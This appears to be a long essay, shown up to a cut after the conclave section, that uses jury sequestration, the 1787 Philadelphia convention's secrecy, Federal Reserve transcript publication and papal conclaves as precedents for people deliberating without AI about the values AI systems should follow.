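# Juries, conclaves and other isolated deliberation as precedents for deliberating about values without AI

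## Isolated deliberation and the case for keeping AI out

Isolated deliberation means reaching a decision while wholly or partly cut off from people and information outside the group. Courts, churches, constitutional conventions and schools have all used some form of it, mostly for reasons unrelated to computers. It may now also help people decide what values AI systems should follow. Companies write down these values for their systems and sometimes ask the public what they should be. Some of the people they ask already talk to AI systems about moral and political questions. If those conversations change what people value, AI systems influence the standard that people hold them to. One response is to let people work out the standard among themselves without AI, much as a court keeps a defendant's friends away from the jury.

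The activity in question is value deliberation: organised discussion of what is good, fair or permissible, here meant to guide how AI systems behave.

### How human values reach an AI system

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns from a huge amount of human text. That text contains all sorts of values, including some no company would want in a product, so the developer trains the model further.

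The basic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it, people sort a model's outputs into good and bad, guided by a policy on which kinds to favour, and the developer trains the model on those judgments to produce more of the good kind and fewer of the bad. The policy matters as much as the raters do, because someone had to decide what counts as a good answer before the rating began.

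Developers therefore also write principles. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published its Model Spec since 2024. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a mixture of background values and explicit rules, and as a shared framework for training and evaluating models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, Claude uses the text to produce conversations in which the constitution might matter, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses, all of which Anthropic can then use to train later models. So part of the rating has passed from people to a model that applies a text, which makes the wording of the text more important. Some of that wording settles large questions. For the present period of AI development, the constitution ranks not undermining human oversight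 above Claude's broader ethical principles. Anthropic gives reasons for this order, but a reasonable person could want a different one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans help draft a constitution, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the company then trained a model on the result. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different procedure, in which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries gave their views without having to read the Model Spec. Each participant looked at between 5 and 20 prompts whose ideal answer is debatable, ranked four candidate responses to each prompt, and explained the ranking. A model also ranked the responses by applying the Spec. Where the two rankings differed, OpenAI looked for a change to the Spec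 that would make them agree, and its staff reviewed the proposed changes and adopted some of them.

### The circle

All of this assumes that people already have the values a developer is trying to discover, which *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues is mostly untrue. It describes preferences as having several layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. All of the layers change as people deal with other people, with tools, and even with the questions researchers use to measure preferences. An AI system that someone consults every day can change them too. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) argues that a relationship with an AI system shapes both the goals the system is supposed to learn and the person's judgement of whether it has met them, so the goals change while the developer is trying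 to meet them.

A little arithmetic makes the circle exact. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person with a personal AI assistant. Call the person's values V and the assistant's picture of those values M, and think of both as positions in a space of possible values. At each step the assistant updates its picture towards the person, closing a fraction λ of the gap, and the person drifts towards the picture, closing a fraction α:

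M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t))

The full model also includes the influence of other people, learning from experience and some random drift. Without these, and for modest values of λ and α, the two positions converge on a point between their starting points, with the assistant's starting point given a weight of α/(α + λ). If the assistant closes 30 per cent of the gap at each step (λ) and the person closes 10 per cent (α), they meet a quarter of the way from the person's original values to the assistant's original picture. An auditor who compared the two at that stage would find a perfect match, but could not tell from it that a quarter of the original disagreement disappeared because the person moved.

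(In the paper, M is a record of the user's own past, so what worries Tomašev and colleagues most is "value lock-in", where the assistant holds people to what they used to think. If the starting picture came from a company's training choices instead, the same arithmetic would draw people towards the company.)

When many people consult the same AI, their opinions can also be double-counted. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI adviser and many users who are all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each user collects evidence privately and tells the adviser what they believe. The adviser pools these beliefs and broadcasts the result. The users treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions, so they count their own views twice. The adviser then absorbs the inflated beliefs and sends them out again. Qiu and colleagues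 prove that the outcome depends on the product of the number of users, the weight the adviser gives each user, and the weight each user gives the adviser. If the product is 1 or less, the users' estimates converge on the truth, and if it is more than 1, they are certain not to. With a hundred users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to values. The proof assumes there is a true answer that the group can miss, and many moral questions have no agreed answer. It also assumes that users never talk to each other and never correct for the loop, and the paper names fact-checking as one of the forces that counteract it. But the double counting happens whether or not there is a true answer. Suppose a company surveys a thousand people about how its model should behave, and most of them agree. If all thousand have been consulting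 that model, their agreement is weaker evidence of what people want than the same agreement among a thousand people who had never used it.

Sometimes AI shapes the documents that guide it even more directly, with little human thought in between. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. In OpenAI's consultation, models wrote the responses that participants ranked, and a model decided how the existing Spec would rank them. In one of the two procedures OpenAI tried, a model also drafted the changes. People kept the final say in both cases. Still, OpenAI warns that the number of automated parts could threaten the outcome's legitimacy, because people find them hard to interpret.

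One objection to singling out AI is that parents, newspapers, churches and schools also shape people's values, schools deliberately, and nobody proposes to void an election for that reason. The best answer is probably that AI is a party to the case, because the people writing a standard for AI behaviour have been using the kind of system it would govern. A very large number of people also use a small number of these systems. That is a reason for care even if no system and no company intends to sway anyone.

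An AI's influence on people's values is not necessarily bad. By the criteria in *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 paper about real conversations with language models, a user has learned something, and their values have not been distorted, if they think an AI's argument over and arrive at a changed view that they recognise as their own. Anyone who wanted to keep the good influence and remove the bad would have to tell them apart case by case, in a way that people with different values could accept. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) calls this a central challenge.

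### AI-free deliberation

AI-free deliberation, meaning deliberation about values from which AI systems are excluded, avoids the sorting by shutting out both kinds. People disagree about how much the organisers must exclude. A chatbot at the table is an easy case, while a briefing paper written with AI help is a harder one. The general idea of setting aside AI-free places dates back at least to 2023, when *It's time for us to talk about creating AI-free spaces*, an article in The Conversation, proposed "AI-free sanctuaries". That article is about activities and physical spaces in general, not deliberation about values.

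Keeping AI out of a group's deliberation is attractive because no AI system then takes part in the discussion that produces the standard. The weakness is that isolation does not remove earlier influence, meaning influence on deliberators' beliefs or values from before their isolation began. Courts face this problem with pretrial publicity, the news and talk about a case that reaches future jurors before the trial.

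### What isolation is for

Institutions that isolate people do so with different aims, and they often mix them.

Some people want to shield deliberators from incoming influence, which is any information, argument or pressure that reaches them from outside, such as a newspaper article or a threat. Secrecy instead keeps what deliberators say from getting out. Either can exist without the other, though people often confuse them because a closed door seems to provide both. A committee that meets in private has almost no protection from incoming influence if its members read the papers every morning and dine with lobbyists every evening. A panel that deliberated in front of live cameras but heard nothing from outside would be protected from that influence without having secrecy.

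Isolation can also force a decision. Confinement is unpleasant, which gives people who would otherwise put off agreeing a reason to agree. This would work just as well if they still received news from outside. Some isolation is meant to deny people a tool. An examiner bans calculators to find out what candidates can do unaided, not to protect them from influence.

Two of these aims apply to an AI system, since it can argue for a view and can also do the thinking that deliberators are there to do. A rule designed to stop persuasion may still allow an AI system, for instance as a "neutral" summariser, whose output then determines which arguments people see.

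Five institutions serve as precedents. In a closed drafting session, delegates write a constitution or similar text in private, mainly for secrecy. A papal conclave locks in the cardinals who elect the head of the Catholic Church, a practice that began mainly to force a decision. A court sequesters a jury by keeping the jurors together in its custody, usually in a hotel, for all or part of a trial, mainly to shield them from outside influence. Election silence is a legal ban on campaigning, and often on publishing polls, shortly before or during voting. It is also meant mainly to shield voters from influence, but it restricts speakers rather than isolating voters. In a supervised exam, an invigilator watches candidates mainly to stop them from using a tool such as a crib sheet, phone or chatbot.

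### Three tests

The same three questions apply to each of these institutions and to any attempt at AI-free deliberation: what are the drawbacks of isolation, can anyone enforce it, and how does it affect the quality of judgement?

The easiest burden of isolation to measure is the extra spending on rooms, guards and staff per deliberator per day, compared with the same process run in the open. An assessment should also count the days that people lose from work and family. Losing those days can change who takes part, so the assessment should include the share of people who refuse or drop out and how they differ from those who stay. It should also consider any useful information that isolation shuts out along with the rest.

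Enforceability is the organiser's ability to prevent breaches, or at least to detect them. It varies greatly with the method, since custody uses guards while isolation by instruction relies on people to avoid outside information when told to. Enforceability can be measured by the rate of breaches, but recorded breaches are a poor guide to that rate because a short list may mean either that people obeyed or that nobody checked. Better estimates come from surveying participants anonymously afterwards, or from having inspectors try to get something past the controls and count how often they succeed.

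Quality of judgement is hard to assess in deliberation about values, because there is no equivalent of an exam's answer key or of the later evidence that sometimes shows a jury convicted the wrong person. One has to look instead at how the group reasoned. In the tradition of deliberative democracy, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) summarises it, a decision gains legitimacy when it comes out of free, equal and reasoned exchange among people who have the relevant information and are open to changing their minds. DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on citizens' deliberation, adds that participants should examine their own values before, during and after the exchange. Some of this is measurable. An organiser can compare the first ballot, taken before most of the discussion, with the last. Participants can try to state the best case against their own position. Several groups can consider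 the same question separately to see whether they reach the same conclusion, and a year later someone can ask the members whether they still stand by the result. Each of these checks can mislead on its own. For example, a group may shift between ballots because one member bullied the others.

All the measures need a comparison with people who decided the same sort of thing without isolation, and a fair comparison is hard to find. When judges sequester a jury, it is usually because the case is notorious, so any difference between sequestered and ordinary juries will be partly due to the cases they heard.

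## Closed drafting sessions: secrecy without isolation

From May to September 1787, 55 delegates from twelve American states met in Philadelphia to revise the agreement that bound the states together, but wrote the US Constitution instead. They told the public almost nothing about their debates during that time, though people outside were free to send them any views they liked.

### Philadelphia, 1787

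The delegates adopted their secrecy rule on 29 May. It required that "nothing spoken in the House be printed, or otherwise published or communicated without leave", as James Madison recorded in *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*. Related rules let only members see the journal and restricted copying from it.

These rules controlled only what left the hall. Delegates were still free to read what they liked, dine with anyone and open their letters. James McHenry of Maryland wrote to his wife on the day the rule passed that the convention was getting down to business, according to the National Park Service's *May 29, 1787*. In the *Letter from James Madison to James Monroe (1787)*, dated 10 June, Madison answered a letter from his friend and explained why he could not report the proceedings. The delegates lodged around the city, and many went to church together, according to *1787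 Constitution Crafted in Secret*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American.

Advice also came in, but secrecy made it less useful because people outside didn't know which questions were still open. On 7 September Jonas Phillips, a Jewish merchant in Philadelphia, wrote to the convention against religious oaths that kept Jews out of public office. He had no way of knowing that the delegates had voted a week earlier to ban religious tests for federal office.

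Unlike cardinals in a conclave, the delegates swore no oath of secrecy, but Teaching American History's *Prioritizing Secrecy* concludes that they mostly kept to the rule. William Pierce of Georgia told a story that may help explain why. Someone had dropped a copy of the proposals under discussion. George Washington, who presided, scolded the delegates, threw the paper on the table and told its owner to take it, but nobody did.

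Madison gave Monroe two reasons for the secrecy rule: it secured free discussion, and it spared everyone a mass of false reports. He added a third in 1830, in a conversation that the historian Jared Sparks wrote down. Delegates who had taken a position in public would have felt bound to defend it for the sake of consistency, but in private they could drop an opinion once they stopped believing it. Madison thought public debates would never have produced a constitution. George Mason had raised the same worry at the start of the convention, when he objected to recording how each member voted. He said a record would make it harder for members to change their minds, and the delegates dropped the proposal.

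Madison's verdict is weak evidence, because he was defending his own work 43 years later and nobody knows how a public convention would have gone. But he did identify a kind of influence that secrecy stops. A creditor or state governor who cannot see how a delegate votes cannot reward or punish him for it. They can still persuade him, because persuasion doesn't depend on seeing his vote.

An AI system can persuade people without watching them vote. If a panel drafting values for such a system adopted the 1787 rule word for word, members could not type the day's debate into a chatbot, because that would communicate it to the company running the chatbot. But they could still ask the chatbot a general question about free speech and bring the answer to the next morning's session.

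### Arguing and bargaining in two assemblies

Unlike the Philadelphia convention of 1787, the assembly that wrote France's first constitution between 1789 and 1791 met in public, in front of galleries whose spectators cheered and jeered. Jon Elster's *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000) compares how members of the two bodies tried to influence one another. They could argue by offering reasons, which succeed if the listener finds them valid, or bargain by making threats and promises, which succeed if the listener believes the speaker can and will carry them out.

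The delegates in Philadelphia made many threats and promises. On 30 June, Gunning Bedford of Delaware threatened that the small states would find a foreign ally if the large ones pushed them too far. In late August, northern and southern delegates traded promises that Congress would not ban the import of slaves before 1808 and that, in return, it could regulate shipping by a simple majority.

On Elster's account, an audience encourages arguing. A speaker can hardly admit in public that he wants a clause because it benefits him, so he has to present it as good for everyone, and may then have to accept other consequences of the principle he invoked. But an audience also rewards eloquence and makes it embarrassing to back down, so there is more arguing but it is of lower quality. Behind closed doors, people find it easier to reconsider honestly, but also to make deals at someone else's expense.

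Two assemblies are too few to settle the matter, and these two differed in more than whether their sessions were open. The French one had about 1,200 members and met during a revolution. Its members also continued to negotiate in private despite the open sessions. In August 1789, leaders of two of its factions met to trade concessions over the king's veto and a second chamber, but they failed to agree.

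### When the Federal Reserve lost its secrecy

A better comparison would follow one group doing the same job with secrecy and then without it. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, unintentionally provided one. Its 19 members are seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed, most members learned that it had archived nearly verbatim transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended this to all future meetings.

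The new policy changed only the secrecy. There are transcripts from before it, when people thought no outsider would ever read their words, and from after it, when they knew someone would.

The committee's chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that publication would stop members from voicing half-formed ideas. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) tested this on meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan opened each policy discussion by proposing an interest rate, and Meade and Stasavage recorded whether each member who spoke after him disagreed with it. After 1993 members were less likely to disagree aloud, even after accounting for the state of the economy and the Fed's own forecasts. Their formal votes, which had always been public, did not change. Meade and Stasavage point out that this pattern is what one would expect if publication was the cause.

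Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, put a size on the drop using meetings from 1970 to 2008. They count a member as disagreeing when the member's preferred rate was at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chairman's. Before 1993 governors disagreed 29 per cent of the time. Publication cut that by about 10 percentage points, and cut the regional presidents' disagreement by about 4. (Counts of this kind need some caution. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, published rates of voiced disagreement that she later had to correct downwards, although she reports that her conclusions survived.)

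Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for benefits of transparency as well as harms. People who expect outsiders to judge them may hide their doubts, but they may also prepare more carefully. The study follows the 19 people who were on the committee in late 1993, covering the four years before and after the change. It separates the part of each meeting where members present prepared views of the economy from the part where they react to Greenspan's proposal. An algorithm sorts the words into 40 topics to measure how wide a range of topics each member covered and how closely those topics matched their colleagues'.

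A change in the economy could also explain differences between the periods before and after publication, so Hansen and colleagues also compare newcomers with veterans, on the theory that newcomers have more of a reputation still to make. The right-hand columns below give the extra change for a member with 20 fewer years in the Federal Reserve. All figures are percentages of the average before publication, and "n.s." marks changes too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

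| Per member and meeting | All members: economy | All members: policy | Newcomers' extra change: economy | Newcomers' extra change: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5 (borderline) | +29.9 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Separate statements | n.s. | −15.7 | n.s. | −33.7 |
| Questions | n.s. | −29.4 | n.s. | −52.1 |
| Numbers cited | +53.2 | +44.6 | +48.1 | +77.8 |

Members talked more, but their policy discussion became less conversational. They made fewer, longer statements, asked fewer questions and quoted far more figures, and newcomers changed the most. Relative to veterans, newcomers covered a wider range of topics than before in the half of the meeting where they presented prepared views on the economy, and a narrower range in the half where they reacted to Greenspan. That fits the idea that publication made them prepare better but also made them more careful about standing out.

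To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues built an influence score similar to a search engine's ranking of web pages. A member scores highly if colleagues, particularly influential ones, later take up the member's topics, though colleagues can take up a topic without learning anything from it. After 1993 newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 1.6 to 12.4 per cent, depending on the measure of similarity between speakers. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain in preparation was probably at least as large as the loss in candour, but they do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

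Some of these results are better supported than others. The Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interjections and exaggerated the fall in the number of statements, but editing alone would not explain why newcomers changed more than veterans. When Hansen and colleagues pretended that the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost no effects, as we would expect if the real change caused the results. The evidence that newcomers became less willing to dissent is weaker. It loses statistical significance when Hansen and colleagues use 70 topics instead of 40, or when they use Meade and Stasavage's own coding of dissent.

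Some of the missing disagreement may have moved into private conversations. Greenspan had predicted that members would settle matters one to one before the meetings. Hansen and colleagues quote Laurence Meyer, a former governor, who recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Their results become stronger when they exclude the governors, so these visits do not explain the newcomers' behaviour, but the meeting transcripts still leave out disagreements that people had in private.

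Less disagreement need not mean worse decisions. Iaryczower and colleagues built a statistical model of 5,570 individual recommendations to estimate how often members recommended the right policy for the state of the economy. Publication improved the estimated odds overall, though it helped in recessions and hurt in booms. In the model, this happened because members who wanted to look competent and unbiased suppressed their habitual leanings towards high or low rates. The result depends heavily on the model, which has to infer what the right policy was. It also has no obvious counterpart in deliberation about values, where people may disagree about whether a leaning is a bias or a considered view.

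Hansen and colleagues describe a compromise at the Bank of England. Its rate-setters debate freely on the first day of their meeting and read out prepared positions on the second. Since 2015 the Bank has committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not transcripts of the first.

### Two leaks

Secrecy only has these effects if members expect it to last. In 1977 seven members of Spain's new parliament began drafting a democratic constitution in private. In November the magazine *Cuadernos para el Diálogo* printed much of their draft, and people across the country began arguing about the unfinished text. Only seven people had to keep quiet, but each answered to a party that had its own reasons to read the draft and talk about it. Private negotiation continued after the leak. In May 1978, while a parliamentary committee was considering the text in public session,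 negotiators for the two largest parties settled many of the disputed articles over a late dinner in a Madrid restaurant.

The US Supreme Court had more control over its people but did no better at keeping a draft secret. In May 2022 Politico published a draft of the opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the case in which the Court later ended the constitutional right to abortion. The nine justices and 82 employees had access to the draft. The Court's marshal interviewed 97 employees and reported in January 2023 that she could not identify the source, though some employees admitted telling their spouses about the draft or the vote.

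The Dobbs leak also exposed the justices to outside pressure. Protesters gathered outside their homes, and in June police arrested an armed man near Brett Kavanaugh's house. The man said he had come to kill Kavanaugh. The majority held, and the final opinion closely followed the draft. Nobody can tell whether any justice in the majority would have switched without the leak.

### Capture, and ratification as a reply

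Thomas Jefferson, then in Paris as the American envoy, disliked the Philadelphia secrecy rule from the start. The introduction to Madison's *The Rules of the Convention* quotes his complaint to John Adams that the delegates had set "so abominable a precedent" out of ignorance of the value of public discussion. Pitseys's *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity* defends publicity even where it makes deliberation worse. One reason to agree with them is that insiders can use a closed room to serve themselves while outsiders have no way to object. The bargain over the slave trade is the obvious example, since the people it harmed most had no representatives at the convention and Madison's notes of the debate were not published until 1840. A closed group of like-minded people may also become more extreme in the direction it already leaned.

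Defenders of closed drafting answer that the public can debate the text later. The delegates' draft of the US Constitution had no force until nine states approved it, each through a specially elected convention. Newspapers printed it within days, and Americans argued over it for months. The votes were close in several states: 187 to 168 in Massachusetts, 89 to 79 in Virginia and 30 to 27 in New York. The public debate also led to a bill of rights, which the drafting convention had refused to write on 12 September 1787, with no state voting in favour. Critics made this omission their main complaint, several state conventions asked for amendments, and the first ten became law in 1791.

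Ratification is a weaker check than that success suggests, because whoever drafts the text chooses what people vote on. If possible constitutions lie on a line from 0 to 100, with the typical voter's ideal at 50 and the existing arrangement at 20, that voter prefers anything between 20 and 80 to the existing arrangement. Drafters who want 79 can therefore propose it and win. The worse the existing arrangement, the further the drafters can depart from what voters want. In 1787 many Americans thought the existing arrangement was failing, and the states ratified the slave-trade clause along with the rest of the Constitution.

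Ratification also lacks whatever protection from outside influence the closed sessions provided. The voters and state conventions of 1787 and 1788 made up their minds amid newspapers, pamphlets and sermons. If a panel worked without AI to draft values for an AI system and then put the draft to a public vote, voters could still ask a chatbot what to think of it.

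## Papal conclaves: locking the electors in

Unlike the Philadelphia delegates of 1787, who could read and hear whatever they liked, the Catholic cardinals who elect a pope may not read a newspaper or speak to an outsider until two-thirds of them agree on a name. Their meeting is called a conclave, from the Latin *cum clave*, "with a key". Medieval officials originally locked the cardinals in because they were taking too long, not to protect them from influence.

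### Rome and Viterbo

In 1241 Rome wanted a pope quickly to lead its defence against the Emperor. According to Vatican Radio (2013), the senator who governed the city shut ten cardinals in a fortress, where one died before the rest elected Celestine IV. The Past's *Viterbo* also describes this as the first conclave. Celestine died about two weeks later, and the cardinals then took more than a year and a half to replace him.

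A more famous confinement followed at Viterbo, a town north of Rome where Clement IV died on 29 November 1268. The cardinals took two years and nine months to choose a successor, the longest papal election on record. According to a chronicle of the time, one camp wanted a pope from beyond the Alps, to suit Charles of Anjou, the French-born king of Sicily, while the other wanted an Italian pope and an emperor alongside him.

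Much of the Viterbo story is legend, but surviving documents show clearly that the town had locked the cardinals in the palace by June 1270. *Sede Vacante*, a reference site by John Paul Adams of California State University, Northridge, quotes many of these documents. On 6 June the people of Viterbo heard a letter from the cardinals in their cathedral. In it, the cardinals excommunicated the town's officials, cutting them off from the sacraments, and placed the whole town under an interdict, a ban on church services. The palace had no lavatories, and the cardinals complained that people blocked their way to the ones outside and abused them as they went. They also wanted two sick colleagues let out.

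Raniero Gatto, the town's captain, usually gets the credit for the idea of locking the cardinals in, but an earlier official may have done it first. A notary's register for January 1270 records that official's excommunication for doing something to the cardinals in the palace, and the Latin verb could mean either that he confined them or only that he harassed them.

The story that the townspeople took the roof off has some support. On 8 June 1270 the cardinals wrote to the town's leaders asking them to release a sick colleague, and they dated the letter "in Palatio discooperto" ("in the unroofed palace"). This is good evidence that the roof was missing then, but not of who removed it or why. The diet of bread and water is more doubtful. None of the documents that Adams quotes mentions it, and later writers may have borrowed it from the rules that the winner of this election later made. Adams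 also rejects the story that Saint Bonaventure suggested locking the doors, because Bonaventure came to Italy in 1271, the year after they were locked.

Accounts differ on how long the hardship lasted. The Associated Press says the harshest conditions lasted three weeks and the election came another 15 months later. The 15 months fit the documents if counted from June 1270. The three weeks are harder to accept, because on 22 August the cardinals were still ordering the town's leaders to end a confinement those leaders had recently imposed.

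Outside influence still reached the cardinals after they were locked in. King Louis IX of France sent two friars to see them in the first half of 1270. In October one cardinal admitted nuns to a convent he had founded, and the witnesses in the palace included a bishop, a notary and Gatto's son. *Papal Election and Murder* (Baker, 2013) describes how Charles of Anjou came to Viterbo with his nephew Philip III, the new king of France, to promote French interests. They were there in March 1271, while the cardinals were supposedly isolated.

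The deadlock ended on 1 September 1271, when fifteen cardinals handed the decision to a committee of six. Any five of the six could elect the sixth, or all six could elect someone else. They had two days to decide, and chose Teobaldo Visconti the same day. He was an archdeacon, not a cardinal, and was on crusade at Acre. The confinement may have shortened the election, but after fifteen months of it the cardinals still needed a different voting procedure to choose a pope.

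### Hunger as a rule

Visconti became Gregory X, and in 1274 he made confinement compulsory. His decree is named *Ubi periculum* ("where there is danger") after its opening words. Arcane Knowledge's *Second Council of Lyons (1274)* prints an English translation of the decree, which sets out the procedure.

When a pope died, the cardinals in the city were to wait ten days for absent colleagues and then move into the palace where he had lived, with one servant each, or two for those in evident need. They had to live in a single locked room without partitions or curtains, though they could use one private room. Food came through a window too small for a person to climb through. Gregory set no limit on food for the first three days. For the next five, they could have only one dish at dinner and one at supper. From the ninth day on, they got only bread, wine and water until they elected someone.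 (English courts used hunger and cold on medieval juries for much the same reason.) The cardinals also lost their income from the Church while the papacy was vacant, and anyone who took any of it had to repay it before he could draw more.

Gregory also restricted outside contact with the cardinals. Anyone who sent a cardinal a message or spoke to him secretly incurred automatic excommunication. Outsiders could enter only if every cardinal present agreed, and only for the business of the election. These restrictions appear in the same decree as the bread-and-water rule, although Gregory's stated worry was long vacancies.

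Gregory made the rulers of the city responsible for enforcing the rules, and they had to swear to apply them in full. If they cheated, they lost their offices and the lands they held from the Church, and the city lost its bishop. The decree also forbade them to make conditions harsher than it allowed. Gregory had reason to worry about both cheating and excessive harshness, because a guard controls access to the electors and may care whom they choose. When the cardinals met in Rome in July 1276, the city's senator was Charles of Anjou.

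Adrian V, who won that election, suspended the decree almost at once. He died on 18 August 1276, according to CSUN's *Sede Vacante*, and his successor John XXI revoked the decree. Later popes restored many of the decree's articles, according to an old Catholic encyclopedia hosted by New Advent. Celestine V began this in 1294, and Boniface VIII made the decree part of the Church's permanent law in 1298.

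This on-and-off history allows a rough comparison of the twelve vacancies from 1276 to 1316.

| Decree in force | Time without a pope | Decree not in force | Time without a pope |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1276 | 11 days | August–September 1276 | 3 weeks |
| June–July 1276 | 19 days | 1277 | 6 months |
| December 1294 | 11 days | 1280–81 | 6 months |
| October 1303 | 11 days | 1285 | 5 days |
| 1304–05 | 11 months | 1287–88 | almost 11 months |
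| 1314–16 | 27 months | 1292–94 | 27 months |

Four of the six elections held under the decree took less than three weeks, including the ten-day wait. Only one of the six held without the decree was that quick. Twelve cases are very few, and the cardinals' quarrels varied from one election to the next, but the decree probably helped. It could not settle a serious split, though, and it worked only if someone could enforce it. In 1314 armed men led by relatives of the dead pope attacked the town where the cardinals were meeting. The cardinals escaped and scattered, and it took two years to bring them back together and lock them in.

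### A veto carried in by an elector

Later popes relaxed the limits on food but kept the ban on messages. Even so, from the seventeenth century the Catholic monarchs of Spain, France and Austria claimed a right to veto one candidate at each election. The Church never formally granted this right, but the cardinals usually gave way because they did not want a new pope to start out as the enemy of a great power.

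A monarch could block a candidate without smuggling a message into the conclave, by telling a friendly cardinal beforehand whom he would not accept. The cardinal spoke up if that candidate came close to winning. Austria stopped Antonio Severoli this way in 1823, and Spain stopped Giacomo Giustiniani in 1831.

The last veto came in 1903. Mariano Rampolla, who had run the previous pope's diplomacy, had 29 of 62 votes and needed 42. On 2 August Cardinal Jan Puzyna, the prince-bishop of Kraków, announced that Emperor Franz Joseph of Austria-Hungary objected to him. Other cardinals protested, and Rampolla's vote rose to 30 that afternoon before falling. Two days later the conclave elected Giuseppe Sarto, who became Pius X. It is uncertain whether the veto decided the election, because Rampolla did not yet have enough votes, Sarto was already gaining, and some cardinals may have wanted a change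 of direction anyway.

Pius X may have owed his election partly to the veto, which he abolished in January 1904. Any cardinal who conveyed a monarch's veto would be automatically excommunicated, even if he presented it as only a wish. The penalty had to fall on the cardinal because locking the electors in could not keep out instructions they had already received.

### Before the doors close

*Universi Dominici Gregis* (John Paul II, 1996) sets out most of the present rules, and *Normas Nonnullas* (Benedict XVI, 2013) amended them. After a pope dies or resigns, the cardinals normally wait at least fifteen full days, and at most twenty, before starting the conclave. Since 2013 they have been able to start sooner if every elector has arrived.

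The cardinals spend much of this time in daily meetings called general congregations. All of them may attend, including those over 80, who cannot vote. They arrange the funeral, draw lots for rooms, discuss the problems facing the Church and hear a talk about the choice ahead. Each swears to keep the election secret, but nobody isolates them. Between sessions they can read newspapers, use their phones and have dinner with a journalist or an ambassador.

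John Paul II explicitly allowed cardinals to exchange views about the election at this stage, but banned them from promising votes. He also urged them to disregard friendship, popularity and the suggestions of the mass media. A rule-maker can do little more than urge here, because locking the electors in later does not undo what they have already heard.

These meetings can greatly influence who is elected. In March 2013 Jorge Bergoglio, the archbishop of Buenos Aires, gave a short speech at one of them about a Church too wrapped up in itself. Several cardinals later described it as a turning point, and within days he was Pope Francis. In 2025 the cardinals held twelve general congregations between 22 April and 6 May, a far longer period of discussion than the conclave that followed. A cardinal could have asked a chatbot to assess the leading candidates at any time during those two weeks.

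### Inside

The electors live in the Domus Sanctae Marthae, a guesthouse in Vatican City, and vote in the Sistine Chapel nearby. They may not write, telephone or send messages to anyone outside. John Paul II also forbade newspapers, magazines, radio and television. If a cardinal has a grave and urgent reason to contact someone, a committee of four cardinals must confirm it first. Three office-holders, including the one who runs the diocese of Rome, may ask permission to contact their offices. People who live or work in the Vatican may not speak to an elector they happen to meet, and officials keep everyone away from the route between the guesthouse and the chapel.

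The electors still need staff. Benedict XVI raised the number of masters of ceremonies, the priests who run the ritual, from two to eight. The staff also includes confessors, two doctors, cooks and cleaners. All of them live or work inside the closed area, and any of them could carry a message, so they need approval beforehand and must swear an oath of perpetual secrecy.

Before voting begins, technicians search the chapel and the rooms around it for hidden recording and transmitting equipment. John Paul II also banned any device that can record, reproduce or transmit sound, images or writing. He meant the ban to protect secrecy from other people's indiscretion and to protect the electors from threats to their "independence of judgment and freedom of decision". The ban would also cover a phone that stores a small language model, which could answer questions without a signal.

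In 1996 John Paul II let the next pope decide how to punish a staff member who broke the oath. Benedict XVI replaced this with automatic excommunication, which takes effect without a trial. The same penalty applies to a cardinal who carries a government's veto or makes a pact about votes. Cardinals also have a grave duty of conscience not to talk about the election afterwards, but the passage that imposes this duty specifies no punishment.

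The electors may vote once on the first afternoon and up to four times a day after that. Each elector writes a name on a slip in disguised handwriting, and officials burn the slips and any notes of the count. After three days without a result, the electors pause for up to a day of prayer and informal discussion, and they do so again after every seven further ballots. If this fails, the two leading candidates go into a run-off in which neither may vote, and the winner still needs two-thirds of the votes. The electors' food is no longer reduced. The remaining pressure comes from the discomfort of being shut in, the waiting crowd and the rule against leaving without good reason.

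### May 2025

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025. On the afternoon of 7 May, 133 electors entered the Sistine Chapel. About a day later, on 8 May, they elected Robert Prevost on the fourth ballot, and he became Leo XIV.

The Vatican confirmed that the cardinals had to give up their phones for the duration, and that the authorities switched off the mobile signal across Vatican City from three o'clock on 7 May until the announcement of the new pope. The press also reported signal jammers beneath the chapel's temporary floor. The Vatican did not confirm those reports, but the measures it did confirm would have had much the same effect.

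### Why enforcement is possible

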